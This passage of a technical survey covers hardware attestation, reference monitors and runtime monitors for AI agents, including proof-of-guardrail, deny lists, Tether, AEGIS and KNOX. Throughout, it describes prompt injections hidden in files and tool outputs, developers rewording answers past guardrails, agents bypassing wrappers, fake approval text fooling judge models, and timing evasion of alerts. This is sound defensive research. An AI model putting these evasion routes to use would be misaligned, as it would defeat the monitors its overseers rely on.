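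Their system separates the public filter from the private agent:

1. The developer starts a public program, f, in a TEE. This wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and handles the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.
2. The hardware measures f.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
4. A user sends a request x, and the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail to get a response r.
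5. The wrapper asks the hardware for evidence that contains Hash(x, r).
6. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one for the published source code, and hashes x and r.

Loading the agent after the measurement keeps the agent secret and lets the developer change it every day without anyone having to approve a new reference value.

Jin and colleagues built this on AWS Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay in the wrapper, and the relay applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They then tampered with the system in three ways.

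| Tampering | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the evidence | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the response shown to the user | Hash of x and r | 100 of 100 |

Any working hash and signature should give these results, so the tests mainly confirm that Jin and colleagues connected the parts correctly. No test involved an agent attacking the wrapper from inside.

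Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. For example, Llama Guard took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. The times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are rough. Creating the evidence took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5, which hardly matters in a chat. The enclave needs a server with enough memory for the whole guardrail environment, which costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server. That is 18.5 times as much, but the total over 30 days is about $138 instead of $7.50, before any charges for the models.

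### A filter that ran can still be wrong

On a set of real chat messages, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged really was unsafe. These two figures, called recall and precision, combine into an F1 score of

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

where 1 would be perfect. A user who receives a valid proof learns only that the filter let the response through. In this test, 13% of the content that the filter classed as safe was in fact unsafe. The published scores imply that roughly 23% of the whole set was unsafe, so the filter reduced the share by less than half.

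These figures are for ordinary messages, but the likely attacker here is the developer, who has a copy of the public guardrail and can reword a harmful answer until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets misleading advice past the guardrail and then presents a valid proof. They write that developers should not advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

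A guardrail also checks only for the problems its designers anticipated. Llama Guard might correctly pass an inoffensive answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

In one version of the system, Jin and colleagues gave the agent attestation as a tool so that it could offer evidence on its own initiative. This evidence proves even less, because it covers the response but not the request. A dishonest developer could ask the agent whether a standard dose of paracetamol is safe, get an attested "Yes, that is safe", and show it to a user who asked about something else. Even Hash(x, r), which covers both, contains no nonce, so a developer could reuse last month's evidence if a user asks the same question again. Users can prevent this by adding a random string to the question.

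Users also have to check the evidence outside the chat. In the published demonstration, the bot's message includes the line "tee_verified: true". Any bot can print that line, so it has no value unless the user's own software checks the signature.

### Code and models outside the measurement

The proof depends on the wrapper controlling the agent, and the measurement doesn't include the agent's code. If the developer loads an agent that can run commands inside the enclave, that agent could switch off the relay or send unfiltered text straight to the service that requests evidence. The hardware would still sign the result with the correct measurement, because it measured the wrapper before the developer loaded the agent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the agent can bypass the guardrail in this way.

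Outside services also weaken the claim. In the experiments, every language model ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an API, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a router of the kind described earlier. The measurement therefore covered the code that called the filter but not the filter's weights. If OpenRouter or the host behind it had used a rounded copy or another model, the evidence would have looked the same. A verifier could conclude only that the published code sent the text to OpenRouter, asked for Llama Guard and acted on the reply.

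Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only a security certificate chosen in advance, which shows that it reached the genuine service. They leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. This stops an impostor on the network, but the service can still substitute a model. For the filter, the better remedy is to run it inside the TEE and include the hash of its weights, as Duddu and He do with their monitor. This would need a machine with a protected graphics processor, since a model of this size runs very slowly in a Nitro enclave. The agent's main model can stay outside the TEE as long as the filter sees everything that model produces.

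### The proposed remedies

Jin and colleagues propose that developers load prompts but no executable code, to keep the agent from bypassing the wrapper. This removes the most direct attack, but it excludes developers whose product is their own code. The restriction may also not be enough for OpenClaw, because a prompt can tell the agent to run a command through one of its tools. The tools would have to run in a separate sandbox that can't reach the relay or the service that requests evidence. The version where the agent requests its own evidence breaks this rule, so the wrapper should make the request after the filter has passed the response.

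Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest another way to handle private code. A public model inside the TEE checks the code against the user's concerns and reports whether it found a violation, without revealing the code to the user. Shumailov and colleagues call this a "soft guarantee", and it should be treated as one, because a developer could hide instructions to the auditing model in the code's comments. Even without them, a model can miss violations, as one did when Xie and colleagues tested audits of the router. This audit would be a useful extra check on an agent that already runs in a sandbox.

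To address the guardrail's own mistakes, Jin and colleagues want users to insist on guardrails and wrappers that the research community regards as best practice. They expect this judgement to come from shared benchmarks and attempts to break the filters, since few users will evaluate one themselves. An approved list would at least exclude a filter that a developer wrote to pass everything. The list would be more informative if each entry came with test results for the exact version, including results against people trying to get past it. A well-known name is not enough, since Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe content in Jin and colleagues' own test.

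Dishonest developers can also use an approved list to learn which filters to practise evading. Keeping a filter's weights secret would stop them from practising on their own machines, but they could still probe the filter through the agent. Users would also need an independent auditor to tell them what the filter does.

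## How can a small trusted module replace trust in the model?

A signed record that a filter ran is of limited use if the filter is a model that misses almost half of what it should catch. An operator can instead leave the final decision about each action to an ordinary program. For the mail-reading agent, the work would go as follows:

1. The model reads the mail and proposes an action, such as sending a reply with an attachment. It has no password for the mail server and no other way to send anything.
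2. A small module, which holds the password, works out who would receive the message and which files it would contain.
3. The module compares these facts with a fixed policy and either sends the message or refuses to.
4. The module writes the proposal and the decision into a log and signs the entry.

Suppose a policy allows files from the customer database to go only to addresses inside the company. Even if the model contains a backdoor or follows an injected instruction, the module will not send those files to an outside address. For this policy, the trusted computing base includes the module but not the model.

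Once a reviewer has audited the module's source code, as the users of the attested router did, a matching hash supports the conclusion that every message the module sent complied with the policy. The verifier doesn't need the hash of the model's weights, so the operator can replace the model every week without publishing a new reference value.

### The requirements of a reference monitor

A module of this kind is a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes one as a trusted component that nobody can bypass and that stops any security-relevant event that violates a policy. The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, which requires the monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify.

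"Always invoked" means that no relevant action can avoid the monitor. If the mail agent can also run shell commands that reach another mail server, the module's policy no longer protects the customer list. The attested guardrail built by Jin and colleagues has the same requirement, since its proof fails if the agent can get around the relay. The module's hash doesn't show that this requirement holds, so the verifier also has to check the parts of the system that close off other routes, such as the network rules and the program that stores the passwords.

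"Tamper-proof" means that the agent can't change the module, its policy or its signing key. The operator can run the module in a separate TEE or rely on the operating system to isolate it from the agent. The second option adds the operating system to the trusted base.

A guardrail model with eight billion parameters could meet both of these requirements but not the third, because nobody can review its weights the way they could review the attested router's 851 lines.

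The log needs protection too, because an intruder may want to delete an entry after the event. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small trusted program called PunkGo that keeps an agent's log in a hash tree. The program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left. Any change to an old entry changes this final value, so an outsider who kept an earlier copy of the value can detect the change. To prove that an entry is in the log, the program supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, which matches the size Zhang measured.

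PunkGo does not protect the log from the machine's owner. Someone with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit the entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang proposes running the program in a TEE, attesting it, and storing copies of the final value elsewhere, but leaves this to future work.

### A fixed list of denials

Access control decides who may do what with which file. Some organisations train a model to answer requests that their written rules leave open. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, study a design in which a small program applies a fixed list of denials after the model has answered. If x is the request, a is the model's answer and H is the set of requests on the list, then

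decision(x, a) = deny, if x is in H

decision(x, a) = a, if x is not in H

When x is in H, the result doesn't depend on a, so no model output can grant a listed request, even if an attacker controls the model completely. This assumes that the program runs on every request and receives a true description of it.

Suppose a hospital lists two prohibitions: nobody may delete an audit log, and no outside contractor may open a patient's record. An attacker has taken over the model and makes it grant every request.

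| Request | Model's answer | Decision with both denials | Decision without the contractor denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse opens the record of a patient on her ward | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| A clerk deletes an audit log | Grant | Deny | Deny |
| A contractor opens a patient's record | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| A nurse opens her neighbour's record out of curiosity | Grant | Grant | Grant |

Removing one line from the list gives the attacker control over every request that line covered. The program has no bug, and if the list is in a separate file that nobody measures, the program's hash doesn't change. The list is therefore part of the trusted computing base, so someone has to review it and the evidence has to include its hash. The nurse's request to see her neighbour's record should also fail, but the hospital never listed it, so the program doesn't protect against it.

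Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured both effects. On E-Document and Workforce, two access policies derived from real case studies, a trained model granted 41% and 21%, respectively, of the requests that a checked list of denials covered. Adding the list reduced both figures to zero without blocking any request that the policies allow. On a synthetic policy, the model granted 27.6% of the unsafe requests that the list didn't cover, whether or not the list was added.

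A longer list would protect more, but people easily write denials that are too broad. In the description of E-Document, only the sales department can send, view or search invoices. A separate rule lets auditors read invoices, so a denial for everyone outside sales locks the auditors out. One of the two researchers wrote 23 denials from sentences like this, and 16 of them refused something the policy allows. Three language models made the same mistake in 63 of 109 denials. The researcher's unchecked list cut the share of forbidden E-Document requests that got through from 30% to 8%, but with it the system refused 54% of legitimate requests.

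Overly broad denials make a system less useful but not less secure. A denial that matches nothing is worse for security, because the operator believes it works. Twelve of the 113 denials the language models wrote matched nothing. One restricted registered private receivers, although all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered.

A program can find both kinds of error by trying every possible request. E-Document has 600,000 possible requests, and the check took less than a second on a 2014 laptop. However, the check needs a complete formal policy to compare the list with, and an organisation that uses a model to settle open cases may not have one. The check also doesn't find a denial that nobody thought to write.

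### What a monitor can enforce

The list of denials treats each request separately. A module that remembers earlier requests can enforce more, such as a daily limit on payments. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a module that watches a program and stops it can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation shows up in a finite record of the program's execution and nothing that happens later can repair it.

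"No customer file leaves the company" is a safety property, because the record shows a violation as soon as a file leaves. No finite record can prove a violation of "The agent eventually answers every customer", since the answer could still arrive later, so that is not a safety property. A two-day deadline would make violations visible, but a module that can only refuse actions still couldn't make the agent write an answer.

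Some policies concern more than one run. Suppose the agent must not reveal, even indirectly, whether a customer has missed a payment. Testing this requires comparing the agent's replies in two cases that differ only in that fact. A monitor has the record of only one run, so it can't check such a policy exactly. It can enforce a stricter one, such as forbidding any program that has read the payment file from sending anything.

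*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents whose tools have irreversible effects, such as sending money. In Ray's model, the module decides on each action before it happens and may not interfere with a run that complies with the policy. Ray proves that such a module can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the module has enough memory to tell whether the record so far is still acceptable.

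A payment limit meets both conditions. Suppose the agent may send any one recipient at most $1,000 a day and has already sent a supplier $600. The module would refuse another $500, because the total would be $1,100, but it would allow $300. It only has to store one total per recipient per day, and it needs a clock that the agent can't change.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the module allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the module can't take the money back. If it refuses the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. Some older theoretical monitors could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both, but Ray's module has to allow or refuse the payment when the agent proposes it. An operator could avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which turns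 the rule into a safety property.

The policy language also matters. Ray proves that if the rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever refuse anything. The question becomes decidable if, among other restrictions, counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. An operator who wants to verify the module should choose a restricted language, because even a short program fails the third requirement if nobody can analyse its policy.

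These theorems assume that the module can check every condition in the policy. Ordinary code can check an address or add up payments. But a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved addresses also requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and in practice a model does this. That model is then part of the trusted base, and it is difficult to test or prove correct.

Ray ran a test agent through 949 attack scenarios, and 45 attacks succeeded when nothing checked the agent's actions. When a judge model with three billion parameters approved or blocked each call, only 4 attacks succeeded, but the judge blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success rate on its proper tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A judge with seven billion parameters blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks through. In a separate test, Ray added a short text claiming that an administrator had approved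 the request. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judge models.

### Inputs that the agent cannot alter

A correct module with a complete policy still fails if its information is false. Suppose the mail agent attaches the customer list and labels it "holiday photos". If the module decides from the label, it will let the list through. To catch this, the module has to read the attachment and compare it with a register of customer files that the agent can't edit. In general, a monitor needs at least one input that the party it monitors can't alter.

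Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati show that the chance of a listed request getting through can't exceed the chance that the program fails to recognise it as listed. When they removed some of the facts about each request in their synthetic policy, the program failed to recognise 59.8% of the listed requests. A model that granted everything got all of those through. An honestly trained model granted only 2.8% of the listed requests, so testing with an honest model would greatly understate the risk. A program that refuses whenever a fact is missing would stop listed requests from getting through this way, but it would also refuse more legitimate requests.

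*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) derives a more precise condition for mobile networks. A learned controller moves traffic between radio cells, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the network nears overload. Some of the monitor's readings come from customers' phones, which an attacker may own. Phones can sign their reports, but a signature only identifies the sender, so a signed reading may still be false.

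Suppose the attacker can falsify q of the readings, and the monitor doesn't know which. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that leaves a safely running network alone can guarantee safety only if any 2q readings can be removed and the rest still determine how close the network is to overload. The number is 2q for the same reason that a room needs three thermometers if one may be faulty. If there are only two and they disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong, but with three, the two working ones agree and the faulty one can be identified.

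Without this redundancy, the same readings can fit both a safe state and a dangerous one. The monitor will sometimes miss an overload if it treats such readings as safe, or interrupt a healthy network if it treats them as dangerous. More computing power doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

The operator often knows in advance which readings an attacker cannot alter. If those readings alone determine how close the network is to overload, the monitor can tolerate false values in all the others. In Al-Eryani's example network, this required three counters inside the base stations, and the monitor then tolerated false readings on all six other channels. With only two counters, it tolerated one or two false readings, depending on where the counters were. One unalterable input is therefore necessary but may not be enough. The proof that enough redundancy guarantees safety assumes noise-free readings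 and a simplified linear model of the network.

Al-Eryani applies the same argument to monitors that judge agents only by the messages the agents write. The agents can reach every input to such a monitor, so it can't tolerate even one corrupted source. The mail module avoids this problem because it sends the messages itself and so has direct access to their contents.

### Attesting how a program ran

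Ordinary software had a version of this problem long before language-model agents. An attacker who exploits a memory error can make a program run its own instructions in the wrong order without changing its code, so its hash still matches the expected value.

C-FLAT, a system that Tigist Abera and colleagues published in 2016, attests the order in which a program's instructions ran, which is called control-flow attestation. Whenever the program moves from one block of code to another, a module in a protected part of the processor adds the block to a running hash, as a TPM does when it extends a register. The device signs the final value, and the verifier compares it with the values for permitted paths. Loops would greatly increase the number of permitted paths, so C-FLAT records each loop separately, with its number of iterations. In the paper's example of a syringe pump, an unexpected number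 of iterations can reveal a wrong dose.

Jinwen Wang and colleagues extended the idea to whole tasks in 2023 with ARI, a system for drones and other autonomous machines. ARI attests a property they call real-time mission execution integrity, which means that the software performed the mission's steps correctly and on time. Timing matters because a correct steering command can still cause a crash if it arrives late. Recording every step in full would slow the machine's control loop, so ARI divides the software into compartments and records each at a level of detail set by a policy.

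Hashing and control-flow attestation are more useful for the small module than for the neural network. The module's hash shows which code the machine loaded, and control-flow attestation can show that an intruder didn't later divert that code from its permitted paths. Neither method shows whether a neural network made a good decision. A typical network carries out the same multiplications in the same order for every input of a given size, so the recorded path is practically the same for a right answer and a wrong one.

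### Tether

Coding agents are harder to monitor than the mail agent because they run shell commands. The text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do, since a command that starts a Python script may also open a network connection. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running each command provisionally:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, and holds back outgoing network requests.
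2. It translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks each action against the policy.
4. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and Tether passes the label on when data moves. In the following example, the policy allows uploads of public files only.

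| Command | Label of the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the sensitive server list over the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor without memory would have to treat them alike. System calls don't show exactly which data a program copied, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missed leaks.

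Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about programs. The policy has 24 rules, and they proved that it has seven properties for action sequences of any length. One property is that data labelled Secret never reaches the text the agent reads. The proof follows the sequence one action at a time. The text starts with a label of at most Sensitive, and the policy allows the agent to read a file only if the file's label is also at most Sensitive. After each read, the text takes the higher of its own label and the file's, so its label never rises above Sensitive. A language model helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust that model because Lean checks every step.

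The proofs cover the policy and assume that Tether translates system calls correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get around the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. The trusted base also contains the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system driver, the network proxy and Lean's compiler. A reviewer can check the policy, but all this software together is far too large to verify.

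Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared it with Auto Mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy given as written instructions. A false alarm is a harmless session that the monitor stopped.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False alarms |
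|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether's perfect score applies only to sessions in which it could model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out other sessions, such as those with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block these operations. They also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rates may be higher on new tasks. The 344 blocked attacks don't show how well Tether would do against attacks unlike those in the benchmarks.

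Even the measured rate could be a burden in practice. Over both benchmarks, Tether stopped 4.7% of harmless sessions. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the operator would get about 47 false alarms for each real one. Some false alarms may still be worth reviewing, since 50 of the 74 in the benchmarks came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every file, which opens secret files even if the agent isn't looking for them.

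Some attacks break no rule about files or network connections. An agent allowed to edit a program can insert malicious code into it, and Tether will record an ordinary write to a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of that model's classifications.

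## Can an agent's actions be attested while it runs?

Tether blocks forbidden actions on the operator's own machine, where the operator can check Tether's decisions. A party elsewhere, such as a regulator or a hospital whose data the agent is processing, has to rely on the operator's account of what happened. Behavioural attestation aims to give that party signed evidence that an agent's observed actions met a stated policy over a stated period. Two systems from 2026 show how this can work. AEGIS records what an agent does and reacts to violations, while KNOX checks each action before the agent can carry it out.

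### AEGIS

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, designed AEGIS for computing clusters, where many research groups share machines and storage. An agent on a cluster runs under a scientist's account and can open any file the scientist can. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the header of a telescope image, telling the agent to steal data, and the agent follows it. The login is valid and the file permissions let the agent open the files. The cluster also has to permit the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, so the stolen data can leave through that connection.

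AEGIS handles a job as follows:

1. Before the job starts, AEGIS gets a profile of what the task requires: permitted files, network addresses and tools, and limits on data volume, memory and running time. The user writes the profile, picks a template, or has a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs it and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't swap in a looser one.
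2. A collector on each machine records six kinds of system call, which cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to and sending over the network, and starting programs. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.
3. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of these records and byte counts and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and gives one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical.
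5. The response depends on the verdict. AEGIS slows the job down for a minor violation, cuts it off from shared storage for a moderate one and suspends it for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

The verifier is centralized because some attacks involve several agents. One hijacked agent can copy data into a shared folder and another can send it out, without either agent's record looking suspicious by itself. AEGIS raises an alert if one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time. An attacker who knew the time limit could presumably avoid the alert by waiting until it had passed.

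Li and colleagues ran four attacks on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them every time.

| Attack | Route | Median delay | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Instruction hidden in shared project data | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Co-location | Instruction left in a temporary folder that two users' jobs share | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Supply chain | Instruction in the output of a compromised tool | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
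| Coordinated | Data passed from one agent to another | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The delays are nearly identical because each attack began halfway through a one-second interval, and AEGIS detected it when the interval ended. With a 100 ms interval the delay was 50 ms, and with a 10-second interval it was 5 seconds. An attack that starts just after a bundle is sent could run for almost a full interval before being detected. The amounts of data are small because the test attacks sent little. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second.

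Li and colleagues also removed parts of the verifier one at a time, in a controlled test that replays fixed attack traces.

| Part removed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 |
| Limits on data volume | 3 of 4 |
| Detection of sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
| Comparison between agents | 3 of 4 |
| Known injection phrases | 3 of 4 |
| All of the above, leaving only rules about file paths | 0 of 4 |

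Removing each part of AEGIS let through only the attack that matched that part. The test therefore shows that every part contributes, but not how AEGIS would handle an attack that none of them was written for. The search for known injection phrases is off by default, and an attacker can evade it by rewording a phrase. Without this search, the controlled supply-chain attack succeeded unnoticed. On the real machine, AEGIS detected the same attack's access to sensitive files and its outgoing data, so a site that leaves the search off may still have some protection.

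Three simpler defences (a network filter against data leaks, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each detected two of the four attacks. A system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none.

AEGIS raised no alerts over 42 harmless actions in six workflows, which included an authorised collaboration between two agents and a job that came close to its data limit. By the calculation for failure-free tests, this result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action, if the actions are independent. Actions within one workflow may well not be independent, and counting whole workflows instead gives zero alerts in six, which is consistent with a rate of up to 39% per workflow. A rate that high would matter to a scientist, because a false alarm can suspend a long computation.

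Runtime overhead is low. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second interval. Recording made opening a file 24% slower and reading one 28% slower in tests that only repeated one kind of call, but in the controlled tests of whole workloads, the overhead stayed below 5% in 14 of 16 configurations.

### What AEGIS's signatures rest on

The signature on a bundle shows that someone with the collector's key produced it and that nobody changed it afterwards. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel and the collector are trustworthy, that the attacker starts without administrator rights, and that nobody has compromised the scheduler or the verifier. They don't describe a TPM or TEE that would protect the collector's key or measure its code. Anyone who takes full control of a machine could feed the collector false events or sign false bundles.

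These assumptions suit the cluster's own administrators, who control all this software and mainly worry about hijacked agents, but not a hospital elsewhere that doubts the administrators. Sokolov compares a signed log from an agent's own software to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder that an outside manufacturer built and sealed. AEGIS falls between the two because the kernel rather than the agent writes the record, but the operator controls the kernel.

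The site could narrow this gap by measuring the kernel and the collector at start-up and keeping the signing key in a TPM. This would give the hospital ordinary start-up evidence, which would not show a later takeover of the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF monitor for agents, also relies on the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads the monitor.

A genuine signature also doesn't show that a record is complete, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. For example, AEGIS's list of six system calls omits `sendmsg`, another Linux call for sending data. The byte count may therefore miss data that an agent sends to a permitted address using `sendmsg`.

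A kernel monitor also provides limited information about what the calls mean. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), this kind of monitor is the hardest to bypass, but it detects calls such as `connect` and `write`, not actions such as "send email". AEGIS, like the runtime checks Spina and colleagues propose, can record the address and size of a request to the language model but not its content.

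### KNOX

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems before they go on sale. Regulators need to see what a system does, but its developer wants to keep the weights secret. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes running the agent inside an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Regulators get a signed record of the agent's actions that contains no weights, and any number of them can check the same copy.

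KNOX splits the agent between two language models. The planner reads the user's prompt and writes a list of tool calls before the agent opens any file or web page. The executor then makes the calls and reads the results. An instruction hidden in a file can therefore mislead the executor but can't change the plan.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor:

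1. The planner lists two calls, a terminal command that summarises the report and an email to the auditor. KNOX stores a hash of each.
2. KNOX adds the system calls that these tools need, the regulations that apply (here the EU's GDPR and the US health-privacy law HIPAA), and a limit of eight turns. The list and these additions form the attested policy manifest. The TEE signs it together with a hash of the prompt.
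3. KNOX sets filters in the kernel that restrict which system calls the executor can make, which files it can reach and how many resources it can use. If the plan had no step that needed the network, the kernel would refuse every connection.
4. The executor proposes the terminal command. KNOX's reference monitor hashes the proposal and compares it with the first hash in the manifest. They match, so the command runs.
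5. The report contains a hidden instruction to email its contents to a stranger, and the executor proposes that email. The hash differs from the second one in the manifest, so the monitor blocks the email and records the attempt.
6. The executor proposes the planned email, and the hash matches. Because this call discloses data, a third language model judges whether it is legal. The judge gets five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. It finds no violation, and the email goes out.

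Every proposal and decision becomes an entry in a record called the attested execution graph. KNOX adds each entry's hash and position to a running hash, as a TPM does when it extends a register, and the hardware signs the result when the run ends. A regulator can therefore detect whether the developer has deleted the blocked email from the record. The hardware also signs a hash of the graph's shape, which reveals a missing or added branch when several agents work in parallel.

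The manifest can't fix everything in advance. In Duddu and colleagues' example, the planned email specifies only a recipient, and the planner couldn't have included the summary's text because it didn't exist yet. A hijacked executor could therefore put the wrong data into an email to the right person. The regulation check might catch this, but only if the data makes the email illegal and the five facts reflect it.

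### How well the four guards worked

Duddu and colleagues call each of the manifest's checks a guard. They tested the guards with three models as the executor and 333 simulated tools that returned placeholder results.

| Guard | Method | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compares the proposed call with the plan | 100% | 100% |
| System calls | Compares calls with the permitted set | 100% | 100% |
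| Stop | Tests for a timeout, resource limit or stop signal | 100% | 100% |
| Regulation, Llama-3.1-8B as executor | Asks the judge model | 100% | 96% |
| Regulation, Gemma-3-12B as executor | Asks the judge model | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Regulation, Ministral-3-14B as executor | Asks the judge model | 100% | 90% |

The tests graded the first three guards by the same exact rules the guards follow, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the code works. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) makes this point about its own monitor, which let no unsafe action through when its policy came from the labels used to grade the test. The result held with a hand-written policy that didn't use the labels. But the same group had written both policies, so the policies' agreement didn't show that either was right.

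The 100% result for system calls also depended on the kernel filters. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74%. It caught every violation that the executor proposed as a tool call, but only 48% of those that came from inside a running tool. The filters stopped the rest. However, the hardware's signed statement doesn't directly cover the filters for each prompt. A regulator can check the kernel's measurement and the manifest, but has to infer that the software installed the filters the manifest requires. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the installed filters to the evidence, but leave this to future work.

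All four guards together added at most 0.083% to the running time with one agent and 0.419% with several. No single guard added more than 0.7%. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, which Duddu and colleagues put at less than 7%. They also seem to exclude the judge's running time. The regulation guard is reported to have added 30 to 53 milliseconds, which is far too short for a nine-billion-parameter model to reason about a law. The baseline for those runs was 29 to 231 seconds, compared with 5.9 to 117 seconds for the trajectory guard, so it probably includes the judge's time.

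Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators approve a system only if the share of blocked actions across many runs stays below a limit. As with test scores, a developer could show only the good runs. A developer could also hide a bad run by stopping the machine halfway through, because KNOX then loses everything it has recorded. Regulators would therefore have to demand a record for every prompt they issue.

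### Refusing an action or detecting it

If the agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, an alert half a second later is too late because the email can't be recalled. KNOX would block the email unless it was in the plan. AEGIS would let the first message through and then stop the agent from sending more, which still helps if the agent would need hours to copy a large dataset.

KNOX requires an exact plan. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, the planner can't specify in advance which flight the executor should book. The manifest has to leave the flight unspecified, or the monitor will block the booking. Duddu and colleagues accept that blocking harmless departures from the plan makes an agent less useful, but argue that this is tolerable in a sandbox, where the purpose is to observe the agent. It would matter more in everyday use. An AEGIS profile only limits where the agent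 may go, so the agent can choose its own steps.

Refusing an action doesn't seem to slow a system much more than recording it, so speed is not a strong reason to settle for detection. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the same Linux feature as AEGIS but attaches to points where the kernel can still refuse an action. The monitor made opening and closing a file 18% to 33% slower, depending on the complexity of the policy. AEGIS's recording made opening a file 24% slower, though the machines and tests differ.

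A cluster could therefore block simple violations, such as opening a forbidden file, immediately. Attacks that involve several agents are harder to block because one machine doesn't have the others' records. A central verifier that reacts within a second may be the best available option for these attacks.

Even a system that refuses actions needs some detection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on cloud servers, assumes that operators will misconfigure preventive controls or attackers will get around them, and uses detection to limit how long an intruder stays. It also recommends a single, rehearsed procedure for shutting an agent down. If the agent can act only through controlled paths, revoking its identity is enough to stop it from acting, even if its program keeps running.

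### A model as judge

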